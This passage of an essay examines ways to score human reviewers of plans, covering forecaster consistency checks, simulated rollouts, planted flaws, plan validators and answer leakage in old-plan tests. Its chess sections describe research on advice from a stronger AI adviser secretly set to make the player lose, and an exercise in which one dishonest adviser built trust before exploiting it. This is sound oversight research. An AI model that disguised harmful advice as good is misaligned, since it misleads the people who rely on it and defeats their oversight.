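- If the permit is late, the project will go over budget: 50%
- The permit will be late and the project will go over budget: 30%

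The first two answers imply that the third should be 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. At least one of the three must be wrong, and researchers can tell this on the day she answers.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks of this kind. One of their examples is an AI model that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. They measure how serious a violation is by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the answers. If a forecaster will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win and 60 cents for a similar ticket on the Republicans, a gambler can sell her both for $1.20 and will never have to pay out more than $1. (Their actual measure uses a more elaborate betting market, in which small inconsistencies cost very little.)

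They then compared the violations with later accuracy. They asked forecasters built on eight AI models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about events that had not happened when the models were trained. Some questions came from prediction markets and others from news articles. A positive correlation in this table means that the less consistent forecasters had worse Brier scores:

| Check | Market questions | News questions |
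|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the permit example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" fits the answers for A and for B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 is the highest of ten results on one set of questions, and the number of forecasters was small, so the combined figures are a safer guide. They are somewhat higher than the correlations between Brier scores and the models' error rates on a general knowledge test, which were 0.55 and 0.38. A second way of measuring violations gave combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship exists partly because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They did not check whether the same holds among human reviewers.

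Consistency is also easy to fake. A reviewer who knows nothing about the plan can pass several of the checks, including the one on opposites, by answering 50% to everything. She would fail the permit check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 25%, not 50%. Researchers should therefore use a variety of checks and not announce them. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks it adjusted for, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate about the world.

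A reviewer can be coherent and still be wrong. Suppose she believes that the river beside the archive's basement floods once in 500 years, when it actually floods once in 20. She can still give matching answers about the flood, the damage and the insurance, and pass every consistency check. Her answers will show that she reasoned carefully from her belief, but only someone who looks at the flood records can tell that it is false.

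## Can a simulated world supply the missing outcomes?

Peer scores and consistency checks can't show that a shared belief is false, because they don't test it against results. Researchers can test it in a simulated world by carrying out every plan, including those the reviewer rejected and those too dangerous to try in real life, and they can often see the results the same day. They can also go back to the start and try the other course of action, which nobody can do with a real town or company.

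### Running a plan with and without one step

Suppose that a simulated town plans to vaccinate most of its residents by December. One step closes the smaller of its two clinics and moves the staff to the larger one, and a reviewer objects to it. Researchers can check her objection like this:

1. Save the simulated town as it is before the plan starts.
2. Run the plan from that save and record whether the town meets its target.
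3. Load the save again and run the plan without the closure.
4. Repeat both runs many times with different random seeds. (A seed is a number that determines the simulation's chance events, such as which nurses fall ill.)

Each run from start to finish is called a rollout. If the town meets its target in 62 of 100 rollouts with the closure and 80 of 100 without it, the closure costs about 18 percentage points. The margin of error is:

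1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.12

The true drop in this simulation is therefore probably between 6 and 30 points, and the reviewer was right to object. Narrowing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 1,600 rollouts of each version.

This comes close to measuring the flaw itself. Running each version only once would be far less useful. If the true chances of success are 62% with the closure and 80% without it, and the two runs are independent, they would give the same result 57% of the time. In another 12% of cases, the town would succeed with the closure and fail without it, which would make a correct objection look wrong.

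Researchers can estimate the difference between the two versions more precisely, with the same number of rollouts, by using the same 100 seeds for both. Suppose 58 seeds lead to success in both versions, 22 only without the closure, 4 only with it, and 16 in neither. The totals are still 62 successes with the closure and 80 without, but the margin of error on the difference falls from 12 points to about 9, because chance affects both versions in mostly the same way. The benefit shrinks as the two simulated towns diverge and the same random numbers start to decide different events.

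The comparison also depends on what the town would do instead of closing the clinic. If it can't afford to staff both clinics, keeping both open isn't an option, and the researchers should compare the closure with something the town could do.

Repeating the runs from the same saved town can't remove the effect of a hidden fact about that town. For example, the larger clinic's freezer may be about to break, though nothing in the plan's file shows it. Every run then starts with the same failing freezer, so the closure will look like a terrible idea, although no reviewer could have known about the freezer. Researchers should therefore start from many different towns that all fit the file, only a few of which have a failing freezer.

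### Scoring forecasts against many rollouts

Rollouts also help with the problem of luck, which made good and bad reviewers look alike when researchers could see only whether a plan succeeded. Suppose the plan with the closure has a 62% chance of success. One reviewer says 62% and another says 80%. If the researchers run the plan once, the first reviewer's expected Brier score is 0.236 and the second's is 0.268. Luck affects each result so much that researchers would need about 110 such questions for the expected gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

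If the researchers simulate the plan many times, they can compare both forecasts with the share of runs that succeeded. They will quickly see which forecast was closer, but they still need to test a range of plans to learn which reviewer is generally better.

### IARPA's FOCUS programme

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, has tried using simulations to score people's counterfactual forecasts in its FOCUS programme. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* reports that little earlier research had measured how accurate such forecasts are. The programme had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations.

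The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on the programme, described one of the simulations, the strategy game Civilization V, in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*. Rival civilizations in the game build cities, trade and fight, and teams had to judge, for example, whether the Incas and the Swedes would go to war. Tetlock said that the game shares several features with real history, such as complexity and chance, but that researchers can find out what would have happened if events had gone differently. He also warned that the game has its own logic, so people have to be careful about applying real-world knowledge to it.

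IARPA spent a good deal on this work. Charles River Analytics' *The “What If” Continuum* puts the value of one team's project at $4.5 million. Another team published modest results. Widmer, Summerville and colleagues (2021), in *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, trained people on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and a simulation called ABStreets. Teams of three then spent 12 hours over six days answering 18 questions about what would have happened under different conditions.

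Widmer and colleagues compared ways of combining the three members' forecasts. The best method included each person's early forecast as well as the final one, and lowered the error score by 0.0066 compared with a simple average. Giving more weight to people who had been accurate about what actually happened in the simulation raised the error by 0.0019. This is a faint hint that skill at ordinary forecasts and skill at counterfactual ones may differ, but changes this small could easily be chance. The results don't include the teams' overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether people were any good at the task.

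Tetlock called it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who reason well about simulated worlds will reason better about the real one. More recent work offers some evidence about this assumption.

### Three kinds of forecast

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a game modelled on the Civilization series. It stops each of 11 simulated worlds at turn 60 and gives forecasters a report on that world, with tables, a history and maps. The forecasters then predict how things will stand 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a certain civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

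The benchmark's design covers three kinds of forecast. If Y means that a civilization will have more than 25 cities, and X means that it is a republic, they are:

- **P(Y):** the chance that the civilization will have more than 25 cities
- **P(Y | X):** the chance among civilizations that happen to be republics
- **P(Y | do(X)):** the chance if somebody steps in and makes the civilization a republic

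An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Half the civilizations are strong and half are weak:

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Share that become republics | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of more than 25 cities as a republic | 65% | 25% |
| Chance of more than 25 cities otherwise | 60% | 20% |

Here P(Y) is 42.5%, P(Y | X) is 57% and P(Y | do(X)) is 45%. Republics reach 25 cities about twice as often as other civilizations (57% against 28%), but turning a civilization into a republic raises its chance of doing so by only 5 percentage points. Most of the gap arises because strong civilizations are more likely to become republics.

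Plan reviewers need to estimate P(Y | do(X)), the probability of outcome Y if someone carries out plan X, because carrying out a plan is an intervention. A reviewer who has noticed that towns with one big clinic vaccinate more people knows only P(Y | X), the probability of Y in places that already have X, and those towns may vaccinate more because they are richer. To score a forecast of P(Y | do(X)) in the strategy game Freeciv, researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in one copy, and play on from both.

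Lee and colleagues tested nine AI models on two such changes: switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. Every model's forecasts were, on average, closer to what happened in the altered world when the model was told about the change, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, is harder to interpret. Adding an empty condition to the question barely changed the model's Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 for the plain question). Adding the real switch to a republic worsened it to 0.360. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But it responded badly, since always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

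### What the Freeciv scores show

In the main test, which involved no changes, the same nine models answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The average worsened from 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead to 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. The models answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they had understood the reports. A study of plan reviewers could include similar questions to distinguish people who misjudged a plan from people who hadn't understood it.

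Luck accounts for some of the error, because Lee and colleagues scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game. They suggest using many random seeds in future. The 4,655 questions also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because they all come from 11 worlds and one unexpected war can make many forecasts wrong at once.

The comparison with ForecastBench, an earlier test that uses real-world questions, is the result most relevant to Tetlock's leap of faith. Models that forecast well in the game also tended to forecast well about the world, at least in the short run. Across 30 AI models, the rank correlation between Brier scores on the two tests was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.69. The correlation was 0.63 for game events 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 for those 150 turns ahead.

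This result is encouraging, but it may mostly show that some models are better at nearly everything. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.1, and their Freeciv scores correlated slightly more strongly (0.48) with a general index of AI capability than with the real-world forecasts. Experienced human reviewers probably differ less in general ability, so the correlation among them could be weaker. The result also concerns ordinary forecasts of P(Y), not forecasts of what an intervention would do.

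There is very little evidence about how well people forecast events in simulated worlds. Lee and colleagues ran a pilot in which ten members of the public answered 24 questions about two simulated worlds, such as how many cities a civilization would have. For each question, they divided their probability among five ranges. On a scale where lower is better, the average participant scored 0.171 and the group's combined forecast scored 0.154. Both were worse than the 0.152 that someone would have scored by giving all five ranges the same probability.

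Lee and colleagues treat the pilot as a check that people can do the task at all, which is fair for a study of this size. But if most people do no better than an even spread, the differences between their scores will be mostly noise, which is a problem for anyone who wants to score reviewers this way. Reviewers would need enough training in the simulated world to develop measurable skill, and that takes time. The FOCUS participants trained on their simulation for an hour before they started.

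Simulations are useful for studying rare harms because researchers can generate as many disasters as they need. Lee and colleagues cite a companion analysis of how well models predict a collapse in a civilization's treasury. The models estimated a value that the treasury would have only a 10% chance of falling below. In the most distant forecasts, it fell below that value about half the time. A reviewer who underestimated risk this much would pass many plans that could lead to a serious loss.

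### Editing an AI agent's plans

*Plan-Then-Execute*, the study in which people reviewed an AI agent's plans for everyday tasks, also used a simulation. The agent carried out the plans by calling mock services, such as banking and travel. About half of the 248 participants could edit the plans and, separately, about half could correct the agent as it worked.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 (misses part of the task) to 5 (covers everything in full detail). These are the results for the two groups that let the agent work without correction:

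| Task | Quality, unedited plan | Quality, edited plan | Success, unedited plan | Success, edited plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 54% | 47% |

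Editing made the plans slightly worse on average, partly because three of the six already had the top mark, so editing could only lower it. But editing improved only one of the three flawed plans. The drop in success was statistically significant only for the alarm.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Those who couldn't edit distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the sound ones. If we count distrust as a flag, their detection rate was no higher than their false-alarm rate, so they couldn't tell flawed plans from sound ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* suggests this was likely because the flawed plans were as neat and logical as the others.

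The participants may not be to blame, though, because the quality ratings didn't match what happened. The credit card plan was flawed but worked 78% of the time, so people who trusted it were usually right about the result. The trip plan was perfect but worked only 6% of the time, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who trusted the credit card plan and distrusted the trip plan would have predicted both results correctly but been scored wrong on both against the quality ratings.

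The currency plan had an even odder flaw. It put two transactions into one step, and the system allowed the agent only one action per step, so the agent always skipped a transaction. A human assistant given the same plan would probably have made both. Whether this counts as a flaw depends on who carries out the plan, and a reviewer can't spot it without knowing the system's rules. (The tutorial did explain them.)

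The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model by current standards. Across all groups, about a third of the plans with top marks still led to a wrong result, mostly because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. Newer agents should make fewer such mistakes, so the success rates are a poor guide to how they would perform. The finding that people trust a well-organised plan too readily may apply better to newer models, since they write even more convincing plans.

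The researchers had the original plan and each edited version, so they could have measured the participants' editing more precisely with paired rollouts, running each version many times with the same agent. Comparing group averages shows that editing the alarm plan did harm, but not which participants made it worse.

### Chess against a stronger planner

The agent in that study was weak enough for the researchers to grade its plans. When a planner is stronger than any human, no panel of experts can do that reliably. Chess programs are already stronger than the best human players, but people can still find out whether a program's plan was good by playing the game.

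Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed using chess to study how people should treat advice from a much more capable AI system. A player would receive suggested moves from a chess program far stronger than either player. The program might be set up to help the player win, or to make the player lose by disguising bad advice as good. The player would know how likely each was, but not which kind of adviser they had. Hostile advisers would be common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

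Their design includes a useful way to measure judgment. The player chooses a move before seeing the advice, and can then either keep it or switch to a suggested one. Researchers can use a strong chess program to compare the two moves. Suppose that over several games an adviser makes 10 suggestions worse than the player's own choice and 30 better ones. If the player refuses 6 of the bad ones and 9 of the good ones, the detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 30%.

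The comparison needs a value for each position. If both sides play perfectly from then on, every position leads to a win, a draw or a loss, which Miller and colleagues score as 1, 0.5 and 0. A move is a mistake if it lowers the value. The databases, in the version the proposal cites, contain exact values only for endings with six or fewer pieces. For positions with more pieces, researchers must use a program's estimate, which is usually much better than a human's but can be wrong.

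Even a perfect answer can mislead, because people don't play perfectly. Miller and colleagues point out that two positions can both be theoretical draws even if one is easy for a human to hold and the other is very difficult. A player who avoids the difficult one may be making a sensible choice that earns no credit in the score. The same problem arises with real plans that would work only if everybody carried them out flawlessly. A fairer test would continue the game many times from both positions, using players about as strong as the person under study. Miller and colleagues mention a program that had some success in predicting human moves and mistakes, and similar programs could play those games.

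Following advice isn't always a sign of trust, either. In a nearly lost position, a player may as well try a suspicious move. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a prize is behind one of ten doors, and choosing the door the adviser points to is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the adviser is friendly. A study should therefore leave out positions where the player has almost nothing to lose.

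### A game with dishonest advisers

Volunteers tried something similar in *Deception Chess* (2023), using people as the advisers. A fairly weak player faced a chess program of intermediate strength. Three stronger players advised him, one honestly and two trying to make him lose, and he didn't know which one was honest. The organiser, who was the honest adviser, later checked the moves with a chess engine.

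The player won, but he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. He said he had concentrated on judging the moves instead of the people suggesting them, and had found it easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. That supports the hope that people can review plans they couldn't have written.

The engine check also showed how unreliable the advisers' opinions were. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended moving the queen to a square where it would attack more of the board. One of the dishonest advisers thought this was the best move, so he made up a warning that the queen might get trapped. The player believed him and chose a more cautious move. According to the engine, the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved the player from a serious mistake. Scoring the player by whether he listened to the honest adviser would have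 counted one of his better decisions as an error.

One win is very weak evidence that people can cope with dishonest advice, because it is statistically compatible with a chance of winning as low as 2.5%. The opponent also played badly and gave away pawns. One of the dishonest advisers spent most of the game giving good advice to build trust, then ran out of time to exploit it. The organiser hoped to run many more games but later wrote that there had only ever been two.

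Showing that advice helps would take far more games. Suppose a player wins 50% of games alone and 65% with advice. By the approximation used earlier to estimate the numbers of plans, showing this difference would take about 170 games with advice and 170 without. At two and a half hours per game, that is about 850 hours of play. Scoring individual moves would give results sooner, since this game alone had 37, although moves in the same game aren't independent.

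### What the simulator leaves out

Chess programs follow the same rules as human players, so a plan that wins in the program also wins in a real game. No simulation of a town matches a real town that closely. A plan can succeed in the simulation because nothing in the simulation's rules prevents it, even when the real consequences would be awful.

Suppose the vaccination simulation tracks doses, staff and appointments, but not whether residents trust the health service. A plan that sends police to fetch people who miss their appointments might succeed in 95 of 100 rollouts, and the scoring would then count a reviewer's objection as a false alarm. Running 10,000 rollouts instead of 100 would make matters worse, because the margin of error would shrink around the wrong answer. The margin measures only chance variation between rollouts, not how well the simulation matches the world.

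The error becomes more serious when somebody uses the simulation to choose plans. Suppose an AI planner tries 1,000 plans in a simulation and submits the one that does best. The plans' true chances of success have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and so do the simulation's errors. On average, the winning plan will look about 23 points better than a typical one but be only about 11 points better. The rest of its apparent advantage comes from errors that happened to favour it.

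A planner that searches harder will find bigger errors in the simulation, such as a loophole that lets staff work at two clinics at once. A reviewer who notices the loophole should get credit, but scoring her against that simulation will count her as wrong every time. Researchers should therefore never score reviewers with the same simulation the planner used to choose its plans, and a second simulation helps only if it doesn't share the loophole.

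Researchers can test a simulation before relying on it, but they have to choose the right test. *DARPA Ground Truth* describes a programme by the US military's research agency that tested social science methods on simulations with known causes. The agency's evaluators checked, among other things, that researchers could study each simulation with a range of methods, that its code matched the stated causes, and that it produced non-trivial results without outside help. These requirements are sensible for testing how well people reason about causes, but a simulation could meet all of them without resembling any real place.

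To score reviewers of real plans, a simulation has to get the effects of the disputed steps right. Matching past totals isn't enough, because a model might predict vaccination numbers accurately in towns that never closed a clinic and still be wrong about what a closure does. The best check would be to simulate steps that researchers have already tested in randomised trials, and see how often the simulation's results match the trials' on whether each step helped or harmed.

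Where no such trials exist, researchers can at least vary the settings they are unsure about, such as how far people will travel to a clinic. If the closure does harm under every plausible setting, they can reasonably call it a flaw. If it helps under some and harms under others, they should leave it out of the score. This precaution covers only the settings someone thought to include, so it would not help the reviewer who objected to the police.

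## Can a study use plans whose flaws or results are already known?

A simulation's results are only as reliable as its rules. Researchers can instead use plans whose flaws or results are already known. They can plant flaws in sound plans, use puzzles in which a program checks every step, or find old plans with recorded results.

### Planting flaws

Programmers plant bugs in code to test reviewers, but a plan is more like a scientific manuscript, since both are long prose arguments that can't be run. In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and tested 420 of the journal's reviewers on it. Richard Smith, a former editor of the British Medical Journal (BMJ), later recalled what seems to be the same experiment, but with 300 reviewers.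 According to a letter in Times Higher Education, he said that none of them found more than five of the eight errors.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them three papers over several months. Each paper contained nine major and five minor planted errors. According to a 2008 analysis of the experiment, reported in *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or about 30%.

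The scores seem to distinguish between reviewers. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of finding each major error in the first paper, the standard deviation of the number found would have been about 1.4. It was 1.9, so reviewers differed by more than those equal chances would explain.

Reviewers who report more of the planted errors may not have noticed more. One of Smith's reviewers, who wrote the letter in Times Higher Education, had told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more. That reviewer would score at most three out of eight on a count of planted errors, although the verdict was right. Researchers should therefore ask reviewers to list every flaw, or give most of the credit for finding the worst ones.

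The training results show why a study also needs sound documents. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes open peer review, trained reviewers found significantly more major errors than untrained reviewers, but the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Because every paper was full of errors, the experiment can't show whether training would also lead reviewers to reject more good papers.

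### What the researchers did not plant

Researchers who plant flaws in plans know what they added, but not what was already wrong with the plans. Suppose they plant a flaw in 100 plans and leave another 100 alone, and 20 of the untouched plans have a flaw that nobody knows about. A reviewer who catches 60% of flawed plans and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will flag 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. The researchers will report a false-alarm rate of 20%, even though 12 of the 20 flags were correct. A better reviewer who catches 90% of flawed plans and wrongly flags the same 10% of sound ones will get a worse reported rate, 26%, because she finds more of the unknown flaws.

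Researchers can avoid part of this problem by making two versions of each plan, one with the planted flaw and one without, and giving them to different reviewers. They then count only comments about the part they changed. For example, if they removed a pump from an archive's flood precautions, they compare how often reviewers of each version object to those precautions. An outside panel can separately judge whether the other objections are right.

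The planted flaw must also matter. An archive on a hilltop may not need a pump, in which case a reviewer who doesn't mention the missing pump hasn't overlooked a flaw. Researchers could ask experts who haven't seen the original plan whether the change makes the expected result worse, or run both versions in a simulation if a good one exists.

Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. If someone deletes the pump but leaves its electricity supply in the budget, a reviewer can spot the mismatch without thinking about floods. More seriously, researchers can plant only flaws they have thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch kinds of mistakes that neither planners nor researchers have noticed before.

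### Letting a program check the rules

A formal planning problem specifies the starting facts, the goal and the rules for every action, so a program called a plan validator can check a plan exactly. The robot puzzle in the first section, with balls to carry between rooms, is an example.

Suppose that an archive's crates are in its old store, its van is in the garage and the goal is to have the crates in a new basement. There are three actions:

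| Action | What must be true first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from one place to another | The van is at the first place | The van is at the second place |
| Load the crates | The van and the crates are in the same place | The crates are in the van |
| Unload the crates | The crates are in the van | The crates are wherever the van is |

The plan has five steps: drive from the garage to the store, load, drive to the basement, unload, and drive back to the garage. The validator begins with the starting facts. At each step it checks that the conditions hold, then updates the facts. After the last step it checks the goal, and this plan passes.

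If researchers delete the first step, the validator rejects the plan at "load", because the van is still in the garage. If they delete the last step instead, the plan still passes, because the goal doesn't mention the van. Validators therefore solve one of the problems with planted flaws, since they show whether a deletion broke anything under the rules. They also provide as many broken and valid plans as a study needs, so researchers can measure both detection and false alarms with an exact key. (They should give credit to a reviewer who says that nobody fetched the van as well as to one who says that the loading will fail.)

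A pass proves that if the starting facts are true and every action works as described, the steps can be carried out in order and will achieve the goal. It doesn't prove that the plan is safe. The validator accepts the plan even if the basement is beside a river, because no rule mentions water. If somebody added a rule that the crates must never be in a building on the flood map, the plan would fail validation, but the validator can't detect that such a rule is missing. It also can't check whether the van will break down or whether the crates are in the old store.

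Formal problems are of severely limited use for studying reviewers. A program can already check perfectly whether a plan follows the rules, so people are most useful for noticing what the rules leave out. A score on formal problems measures care and logic, but researchers would need separate evidence that it predicts skill at reviewing real plans.

### Old plans and people who know the ending

Old plans already have real results, so researchers don't have to wait for them. They can give a reviewer the file as it stood before the work began and ask how the plan will turn out. But the reviewer may already know the result, or an AI model helping her may have been trained on it, a problem researchers call leakage.

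Most work on leakage concerns AI forecasters and questions about news events. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) collected hundreds of questions with known answers and stored tens of thousands of web pages for each, so that AI models could research the questions offline. The results suggest that this method, called pastcasting, can produce scores comparable to those from live forecasts.

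Such a test soon goes out of date, because newer models learn about the events in training. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) replaced the original 299 questions with 1,417 that date from October 2025. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, already appeared to use knowledge of later events on the new questions. FutureSearch, the company behind both sets, has since published a third set of 2,386 questions, asked as of April or May 2026.

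FutureSearch checked the third set for leakage by asking Claude Opus 5, whose stated cutoff was May 2026, five questions about events that month, such as who won the Kentucky Derby. The model got none right. Its lead over other models was also no larger on the questions whose answers came soonest. Both results suggest that leakage was not a major problem, but FutureSearch acknowledges that recent knowledge may still have helped the model search more effectively. The company also has a stake in the result, since its own top-ranked forecaster includes Opus 5.

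Questions that resolve in two months can feasibly be replaced. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes an automated way to produce new ones for any past date. Plans present a further difficulty because they often take years. A model trained last year can't know how a ten-year building project that finished last month turned out, but it may know that the project was already four years late.

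Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not work reliably. Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found signs that language models used later knowledge when predicting companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies, and they discuss the limits of using instructions to prevent this. Research on hindsight bias shows that people also struggle to ignore an outcome when told to. Choosing obscure plans reduces the problem for human reviewers, as it does for judges.

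### Search tools that reveal the result

A reviewer who has never heard of a plan can still find out what happened by looking things up. Limiting a search to pages from before the plan began doesn't prevent this. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained a major clue from after the cutoff, and for 41% a page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. (An AI model made these judgments, and it agreed with people on 76% of a sample.) One article from 2016 had a sidebar of related stories, including one about a 2023 missile launch that answered the question.

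El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions whose answers had leaked. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages, about the same as answering 50% every time, and 0.11 with pages containing strong clues.

Storing old copies of pages prevents leakage much better than filtering by publication date. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI engineering work, includes a check on 150 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With stored copies, a model did as well as the market's prices. With only a date filter, it beat the market by 0.052 in Brier score. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on FutureSearch's third set is 0.011. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but leakage could easily affect scores more than the difference between two good reviewers does.

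Even when a search tool returns only stored pages, their order can hint at what happened later. FutureSearch's tool runs a live Google search and removes any page it has no stored copy of, so today's interests affect the ranking. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19. If a bridge later failed because of its bolts, a search on the bridge might put an old article about bolts near the top. The safest choice is to give reviewers a fixed file and no search tool.

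### Old plans that give themselves away

Including a plan in a study can reveal how it ended. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, a question that could have been asked in 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the answer was settled by 2025 can deduce that it is no. They found that at least 10% of the questions in one published dataset were trivial for similar reasons. Likewise, if a study in 2026 includes a twenty-year plan from 2015 whose final result is reported as known, the plan probably ended early. Researchers should use only plans whose results would be known by now whether they had succeeded or failed.

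The surviving records are also a biased sample. Paleka and colleagues note that the news covers events that happened more than events that didn't, and that companies get less coverage after they close. Plans that led to a public inquiry are likely to leave extensive records, while plans that succeeded uneventfully may leave almost none.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 old plans failed, and the files survive for half of the failures and a tenth of the successes. Researchers will have files for 100 failures and 80 successes. A reviewer who knows only that a fifth of such plans fail will give each plan a 20% chance of failure. Her Brier score would be 0.16 on all 1,000 plans, but it will be 0.37 on the surviving files, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%. Researchers could correct for this by weighting if they knew how likely each file was to survive, but they will rarely know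 that.

### What an old result can score

A plan's result can show whether a forecast was close without showing whether the plan had a flaw. Liptay and colleagues asked expert forecasters to examine 130 of Claude Opus 4.6's worst forecasts, and the experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24. To limit hindsight bias, the researchers had chosen some of the 130 because a stronger AI forecaster, also without access to the outcome, had done much better on them.

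One of the 24 concerned a Nigerian university union's plan to hold a two-week warning strike, followed by an indefinite one. Opus gave a 72% chance of a strike that would meet the question's conditions, relying heavily on the union president's statement that there would be "no going back". But the president had also said that the union would meet to decide when to begin the indefinite strike. The better forecaster gave 30%, and the union eventually signed an agreement instead. Expert reading can therefore identify specific flaws behind some old results, but it is slow and most bad results won't yield one.

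### Results that nobody has published

Researchers can reduce leakage by using finished work that isn't public yet. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents this way in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the main research question, six days and $3,000 of AI use. The agents could search the web, but the original papers' findings weren't there. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

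The authors had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in unusual depth. But they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample. The protection is temporary, since one of the original papers is already public.

The study scored finished work rather than plans. Both authors thought the agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong later by abandoning those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The final grades would have counted against a reviewer who approved the initial ideas, even though the experts liked them too.

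The agents also used an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. Kirgis and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the reviewer could recognise quality, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same. Adding a paper that deserved acceptance would have been more informative than adding another bad one.

Researchers could ask laboratories for the original proposals for finished but unpublished experiments, then score reviewers on how well they forecast the results. These could include failed experiments, which are missing from studies that use pairs of published ideas. But laboratories would choose what to share, and they would have no results for proposals they turned down.

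### One objection under three answer keys

Suppose a reviewer objects that the archive's new basement could flood, and that the river floods about once in twenty years. She is right, but her score depends on the key:

| Answer key | What it can score | How it treats her objection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Whether reviewers name the flaws the researchers added | A catch if the researchers added the basement, but a false alarm if it was in the original plan |
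| Plan validator | Whether reviewers spot broken rules, and where | A false alarm, unless a rule covers flooding |
| Old plans with results | Verdicts and forecasts | Correct if the basement flooded, which has about a 40% chance of happening within ten years |

None of these studies gave the same reviewers more than one kind of test, so they can't show whether people who are good at finding planted flaws are also good at checking rules or forecasting results.
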